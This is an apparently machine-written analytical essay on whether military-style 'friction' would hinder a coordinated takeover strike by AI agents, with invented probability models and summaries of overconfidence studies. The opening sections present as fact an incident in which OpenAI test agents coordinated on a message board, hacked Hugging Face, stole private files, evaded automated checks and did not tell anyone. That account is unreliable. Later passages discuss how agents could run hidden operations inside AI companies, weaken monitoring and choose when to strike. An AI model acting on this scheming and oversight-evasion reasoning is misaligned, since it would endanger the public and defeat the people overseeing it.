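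Recruitment was even faster. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around that time soon joined the attack, although some may have helped only briefly. About 20% were participating when an agent first showed that it could obtain private files from Hugging Face. Cotra notes that most of the attackers were fairly new arrivals that found an attack in progress and decided it might be useful.

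The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some thought it was wrong. Yet when the investigators searched all the records, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. One reasoned that it had no user to tell. Cotra points out that agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email.

However, OpenAI found that some agents read the board and refused to take part. One commented, "clearly unethical. We won't." A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. The agents were copies of one or two models in much the same situation, so copies can evidently disagree about whether to join an attack. None of the dissenters reported the others, but in a real plot a few saboteurs could do nearly as much damage as an informer.

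The agents gave up other scruples easily. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run its code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, though the second agent had no more authority than the first. In a human conspiracy, a doubter may need a lot of persuasion, and may talk to an outsider while deciding.

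### How serious was it?

Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any misalignment incident previously made public. Compared with the cheating on record six months earlier, she wrote, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was describing how far AI had moved, not giving a probability. The takeover she describes is gradual. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could draw in newer models, weaken monitoring and slowly gain control over the AI the company builds next. Governments and armies might depend on that AI by then. A gradual takeover would give agents time to recover from many of the failures seen in July.

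OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but gives reasons to think agents would behave better in ordinary use. It had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym was up to 100 times lower when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI studied this incident while improving its monitors, so they might do less well on a new one.

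If 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would otherwise break the rules, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten. Even one could matter, since a single agent founded the main board in July. Ten agents would be much easier to stop than a thousand, but only if somebody was monitoring them.

The conditions also made this behaviour unusually likely. OpenAI had given a hacking test to agents trained for persistence, and many of them had a task with no honest solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board.

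METR warns that its analysis agents might have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. Until their third visit, the investigators could not tell whether the holds and vetoes had any effect or were just play-acting. They became convinced that the effect was real after tracing whole projects from one agent's proposal to another's result. This is good evidence that much of the coordination was real, though it doesn't establish how efficient the coordination was.

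The agents also benefited from friction among the people responsible for them, as Watts would have expected. A team at OpenAI saw signs of the messages and of forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the shared service crashed in July, the leaders handling that incident did not understand what the messages meant. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI took four more days to connect the attack to its own agents.

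### How the attack differed from a strike

The agents in the July attack did not have to act at a set time. They joined over many hours as they heard about it, and one that arrived late could still be useful. Failed attempts did little to set the attack back, because any agent that found a way in could show the others. In a strike, the agents at each site would have to succeed at the set time, without first seeing another agent do it.

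The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They often tried to evade automatic checks, but very rarely reasoned about whether a human might notice them. Their own traffic had crashed the shared service only days before. The case is therefore weak evidence for or against agents' ability to operate in secret. It shows that a large group can go unrecognised for over a week without proper monitoring, but not whether agents could stay hidden for months from people looking for them.

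The agents' aims also made cooperation easier. Most of the agents on the board needed the same thing, a general way to pass an impossible test, and one agent passing didn't stop others from passing. Agents seeking power might have more to fight over. But the July agents started with separate tasks and no instruction to help each other, while the instances in a planned strike would share a goal from the start.

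A plan made beforehand would also have prevented much of the confusion, by giving every agent a name, a signing key, a mailbox and a part of the work instead of leaving them to invent all this during the attack. Planning would have helped much less with the grader. The coordinator believed in the second check as firmly as the agents it directed, so any plan it drew up would have included a way around that check.

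## Would these failings replace human friction or outweigh it?

AI agents would avoid several human failings but have others of their own. Which set would hinder an attacker more depends mainly on how many failures the plan can tolerate. Agents can have the advantage when the strike must succeed at every site, even if they fail more often on average. People may have the advantage when the plan can tolerate failures at a few sites, provided that none of those failures reveals it.

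### What disappears and what stays

| Human source of friction | Does it disappear for AI agents? | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Yes | Instructions and early findings dropping out of a limited context |
| Fear | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | More deception under pressure |
| Misread orders | Partly | Instances reading the same order in different contexts |
| False reports | No | Hallucination and overclaiming |
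| Delay | Partly, because messages are fast | Unread messages, sites that aren't ready, queues for a busy coordinator |
| Rival commanders | Mostly, if the agents share a goal | Conflicting assignments |
| Disloyalty | Mostly, if the agents share a goal | Instances that refuse or sabotage, newer models with other aims |
| Lack of experience | No | Distribution shift |
| Mistakes that vary from person to person | Mostly | Correlated failure across copies |
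| Weather, breakdowns and power cuts | No | The same |
| Resistance | No | The same, from opponents who may control the agents' computers |
| Dependence on human helpers | No, unless the plan needs none | The same |

Agents' main advantages over human soldiers are that they don't tire or feel fear, and probably that they are more loyal. The loyalty advantage is less certain because a few of OpenAI's agents tried to stop the others in July, though none reported them. Agents' main disadvantages are false reports and shared mistakes. Armies also get plenty of bad reports, but their units seldom all make the same mistake at once.

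Weather and breakdowns could hinder agents more than soldiers. A patrol that loses its radio can carry on with the orders it has, while an agent can do nothing without electricity and a working computer. The computer usually belongs to somebody else, who can switch it off. If the plan needs people to move, repair or open things, it also faces human friction, because helpers get tired, grow suspicious and tell others.

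Opponents can also create friction on purpose. RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) describes the strategist John Boyd's margin notes in his copy of *On War*. Boyd complained that Clausewitz thought only about overcoming friction, and asked why a commander should not magnify the enemy's. Developers could do this to disloyal agents simply by changing tools and procedures often, so that whatever the agents had secretly learned went out of date.

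### Two forces and a hundred sites

An example with invented numbers compares the two kinds of friction. A human force and an AI force each plan to act at 100 sites. Each human team has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. Each AI instance has only a 0.1% chance of failing by itself, but there is also a 20% chance of a shared failure that stops them all.

If all 100 sites must succeed, the chances are

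people: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

agents: 0.8 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 72%

If 90 sites are enough, the human force almost always succeeds, because losing more than ten teams is extremely unlikely. The AI force succeeds about 80% of the time, because spare sites don't help against a shared failure.

The agents do better than people at the all-or-nothing plan, even though they are much less reliable on average. Each instance fails about 20% of the time, counting the common failure, so the AI force loses 20 sites on average and the human force loses one. But most of the agents' failures happen together, which gives them a better chance of having no failures at all. The chance of a common failure would have to reach about 60% before people did better at this plan.

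Having two sites to spare is enough to reverse the result. The agents are still slightly ahead with one to spare, at 80% to 74%, but the human force is ahead with two, at 92% to 80%.

So far we have assumed that no single failure can stop every human team, which favors the human force. But in a secret operation, one informer can do so. Suppose the force has 1,000 members, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of giving the plan away. The chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

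| Force | All 100 sites needed | 98 are enough | 90 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no informers | 37% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| People, any of 1,000 may inform | 13% | 34% | 37% |
| Agents | 72% | 80% | 80% |

When the risk of informers is included, the agents have a better chance than humans under every plan in the table. If the agents needed 100 human helpers who were just as likely to inform, the agents' chance of success would fall from 72% to 65% when every site is needed, and from 80% to 72% when 90 sites are enough.

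The comparison therefore depends on how often a common failure would stop the agents and how often disloyalty would stop the people. Nobody has measured either rate for anything like a strike. Agents had both kinds of trouble in the July attack, when a shared false belief misdirected hundreds of them for days and an outside process stopped all the known coordinators in one night. One case isn't enough to tell whether 20% is too high or too low.

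### How much friction do different writers expect?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect very little friction from a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. They write in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI able to kill everyone "is not the sort of AI that makes clumsy mistakes". Bostrom makes the best argument for this view, which is that such an AI would not choose a plan whose flaws people could foresee. It would presumably account for its copies' shared blind spots and its agents' overly optimistic reports.

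But great general ability doesn't rule out gross mistakes in particular areas. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) gives human examples: Isaac Newton devoted much of his time to alchemy, and Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, became a creationist late in life. The superhuman Go programs that lost to people who had learned one trick are more direct evidence. An AI can guard against an unknown blind spot only by leaving wide margins for error. If it were as far ahead of people as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, those margins might well be enough. Their claim has little bearing on weaker AI systems, which would exist first.

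Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues instead from the number of AI systems. If they had human-like skills, wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people or more so, they would already be a "civilization-level problem". On this view, the agents could win even if they suffered as much friction as human soldiers do. Armies have conquered whole countries in spite of it.

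The main weakness in this argument is that a population of copies varies less than a human population. Ten copies judging the same question may be worth less than two independent judges. But this limits their judgement much more than their labour, since a million instances can still do a million different jobs. Karnofsky's population would resemble an enormous army with a very small general staff. It could be formidable in a long war, where it could replace its losses and learn from its mistakes, but it would have less of an advantage in a single strike, which one bad decision by the staff could ruin.

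Like Watts, other writers on war expect technology to exchange one kind of friction for another. New sensors, networks, autonomous systems and computers seem to reduce some aspects of friction, according to Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, but they amplify others and may add new ones. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, goes further and expects AI to make the fog of war worse. Hughes, a US Air Force pilot, gives four reasons:

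- Commanders demand more of each person as the tools improve.
- AI interprets events differently from people.
- Faster weapons leave less time to think.
- AI makes deception cheaper, and opponents can deceive the AI too.

For the second reason, Hughes cites a RAND wargame with human and machine players. The machines tended to treat a withdrawal of forces meant to calm a crisis as an advantage to pursue, and a forward move meant to show determination as an imminent attack. For the fourth, Hughes cites researchers who used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

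Like part of Watts's argument, much of this depends on having people in the force. Hughes is writing about soldiers who use AI, and according to Gardner's article, friction will last as long as humans are involved in war. Hughes's claim that AI interprets people by matching patterns, without any idea of another mind, is also out of date. Recent models reason explicitly about what others intend, though they sometimes get it wrong, as when the instances on Anthropic's shared server mistook each other for saboteurs.

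Even so, two of the four reasons apply to agents directly, because agents can misjudge people and people can deceive them. The first reason also has a counterpart, because a planner with more reliable agents may attempt a more demanding plan, and if it kept raising its ambitions, it would face as much friction as before. All four reasons apply to the defenders, who would be people relying on AI in an emergency.

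Others think that AI that makes mistakes is a more likely danger than AI that makes none. An accident can happen if people give important work to a system that does it badly but sounds convincing, even if the system has no secret plan or hostile aim. titotal imagines a well-meaning logistics AI that mislabels a deadly strain of smallpox and sends it to a food laboratory. In this case the AI's errors cause the harm, whereas they would hinder a planned strike.

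Accidents of this kind would mostly happen one at a time, which would give people a chance to respond. But if a single model did the same job in many places, a common failure could look rather like a strike that nobody intended. AI progress has also weakened part of the case, because titotal's examples of AI errors come from ChatGPT 3.5. But people give better systems more important jobs, so the danger shrinks only if the systems' reliability improves faster than people's dependence on them grows.

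### Would an AI wait until it was reliable?

An AI that knew its own error rate would have no reason to strike while it was likely to fail. It could wait for better models, test its tools and reduce the number of things that had to go right. If so, the friction of present agents might delay a strike but would offer little protection once the AI was likely to succeed.

Waiting has a cost, though, because people may discover the plot or shut the AI down, and a rival AI may act first. Suppose a plot would succeed 60% of the time now and 90% of the time after another year of preparation. If there is a 3% chance each month that something ends the plot, it lasts the year 69% of the time (0.97¹²). Waiting then gives

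0.69 × 90% ≈ 62%

so it is barely worthwhile. If the monthly risk is 5%, waiting gives only 49%. An AI that understood all this perfectly would strike at once and accept a 40% chance of failure. Knowing its own error rate would not be enough to make it wait.

The argument also depends on the AI knowing its error rate. Recent studies show agents usually overestimate their chances of success, often by a lot. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. For each finished program, another instance of the same model estimated the chance that the program was correct. This instance could read the files but not run tests.

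In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They had it choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. After they removed conjectures that were unclear or already settled, 87 remained. The model predicted that it would settle about 54 of these, and it settled nine.

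| Model | Task | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

Settling nine open conjectures is a remarkable result. The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems probably widened the gap, because anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will tend to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. A planner that picks the most promising of many plans will likewise tend to pick one it has overrated.

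The model's estimates were still informative. In about 71% of pairs made up of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, it had given the settled one the higher estimate. It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. Such a model could be fairly good at choosing the best of several plans but very bad at judging whether that plan was good enough.

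Overconfidence would make an AI strike too early. Suppose a planner has GPT-5.2-Codex's record of expecting to succeed 73% of the time and succeeding 35% of the time, and its plot has a 3% risk of ending each month. The plot has a 69% chance of lasting a year, so even if the planner were sure that a strike in a year would succeed, it would prefer the 73% chance it expects from striking now. If a year's preparation would really have raised its chance of success to 90%, waiting would have given it a 62% chance overall, compared with 35% for striking now.

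*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides evidence that agents act on their inflated estimates. The researchers offered models a series of nine contracts for programming work. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost one if it failed, and the researchers chose the contracts so that it could complete about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. No model fully lost its overconfidence, but after some failures the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down more contracts and made more money, while others hardly changed.

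Agents don't reliably judge their chances better as they progress through a task, either. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time. Their doubts predicted failure well only near the end. An AI might similarly discover how poor its chances were only after committing itself to a strike.

### Can agents learn their own limits?

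Overconfidence looks correctable on ordinary tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting computer tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, was 13 to 15 percentage points too optimistic, and two small models were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. One small model gave itself an 88% chance on a task it failed in all 32 attempts. But better models do not always judge themselves more accurately. Barkan and colleagues found that self-assessment on short tasks improved steadily across the Claude models but not across the GPT or Llama models.

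Training can also reduce the error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence close to the actual outcome. In a text game about household tasks, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

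Kaddour and colleagues got an even larger improvement without any training, by fitting a simple statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. The correction cut the average gap from 42 points to one. An agent with a record like this could correct itself in the same way, by remembering that it succeeds about a third of the time when it is three-quarters sure.

But each of these methods needs many past outcomes on similar tasks, and there are none for a worldwide strike. An AI could correct its estimates for familiar parts of the plan, such as writing a program, and still badly misjudge how people would react. Asking other models might not help. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks before starting, but were right on only 13% of those. When the researchers told the models to look for faults, the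 models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

People overestimate themselves too, and generals have started many wars expecting to win quickly. Barkan and colleagues had no human results on the same tasks. They cite other research in which models distinguished questions they could answer from those they couldn't about as well as people did. They conclude that overconfidence limits some of the present danger from misaligned AI, but that models' self-knowledge could improve rapidly.

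### The most overconfident AI goes first

If several AI systems were plotting separately, the first to attack would probably be one that greatly overestimated its chances. titotal named this idea after Leeroy Jenkins, a player who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed in a well-known video of an online game.

In titotal's simplest simulation, a thousand hostile AI systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare. The right answer is ten, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds fall between eight and twelve. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. With only ten systems, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years. Each system has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that all ten wait long enough is 1 in 1,024. With three systems, it is 1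 in 8.

Copies of one model would not guess independently, though. Suppose the errors in their estimates correlate at 0.91, as the errors of copies did on rough estimates of other quantities. The part of the error that differs between copies then has a standard deviation of only 0.6 years, and the earliest of a thousand copies would attack after about eight years on average. One reckless copy is therefore less likely to spoil the strike by attacking too early, but if the copies' shared estimate is too low, they will all attack before they are ready. The large gaps in titotal's simulation are more likely between different models.

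In another version, developers release new systems over five years, and the later ones need less preparation and estimate more accurately how much they need. In the median run, the first attack comes after 1.7 years, from a system that needed several more years of preparation, and the better systems arrive too late to prevent it. The attackers do succeed in a version that lasts 50 years, where the earliest systems would need a century of preparation. There, even an overconfident early system plans for so long that a much better one overtakes it.

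titotal presents these simulations as illustrations, and their results depend on the assumptions. If AI improved extremely fast, a system might go from harmless to unbeatable before any weaker one attacked. A cautious AI might also wait until it was almost certain of success, as in Yudkowsky's account. titotal answers that every hostile AI would have to be so cautious, and that a weaker one may be desperate because it expects its developer to replace it. This reply is persuasive if there are many independent plotters, but much less so if there is one.

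### Turning together without a plan

The timing argument also depends on somebody choosing the time. Anderson warns of "sudden turns", in which large groups of agents begin to act against people without plotting beforehand. He thinks this could happen if agents passed a harmful idea or habit to one another, as some did in July, or if something they share, such as a company's main code repository or a very common website, changed the behaviour of every agent that came across it.

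A test for hidden goals would find nothing, because no agent in such a group would have been hiding one. The agents also would not wait until they were reliable, since none would have been planning an attack. Anderson considers this less dangerous than deliberate, coordinated plotting but thinks AI companies underestimate it. He also cites research that found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

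A sudden turn would avoid the long secret preparation that gives people time to discover a plot. In most other respects it would have more friction than a planned strike. The agents would have no agreed roles, tested tools or date. They would also turn at different times unless they all encountered the cause at once. If an altered file turned 5% of the remaining agents each hour, only about half would have turned after 14 hours. People monitoring the agents could notice the first to turn and stop the rest, but if the monitoring were poor, 14 hours might not be enough time.

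### If a strike partly failed

A strike that fails by the attackers' standard can still do great harm. In the example with a hundred sites, the human force fails 63% of the time if it needs every site, but in those failures it still succeeds at about 98 sites on average. When the AI force fails at the same plan, nothing happens at any site in nearly three quarters of cases, because a common failure has stopped it everywhere. People should therefore much prefer attackers who fail together. The drawback is that a strike that never starts may leave no visible sign, in which case the attackers can correct the fault and try again.

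Recovery from a partial strike would depend on what survived among both people and agents. If the strike cut off power or communications, it could cause great suffering but also disable the agents. If the agents kept running, people would have to shut them out during an emergency, perhaps without the AI systems they normally used for such work. titotal suggests that a failed attack might also provoke other attacks, as hostile systems that had been waiting rushed to act before people tightened security.

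titotal nevertheless expects failed attacks to protect people in the long run. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident slowed nuclear power for a generation. A series of failed AI attacks would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. titotal therefore wants defences against AI that is dangerous but beatable, which people neglect if they assume that any hostile AI would be sure to win.

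Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn the right lesson from an AI disaster that left survivors. Such a disaster would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, and its developers could blame misuse or argue that a smarter system would have behaved better. They point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. NASA did learn from the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, but its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause, whereas AI developers do not understand their models that well.

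According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a warning shot has to be plausible, timely, visceral and sudden to be effective. A partly failed strike would be sudden and visceral, and few people would call the danger implausible afterwards. Whether the warning came in time would depend on how much the agents had already destroyed and whether people could still find and stop those that remained.
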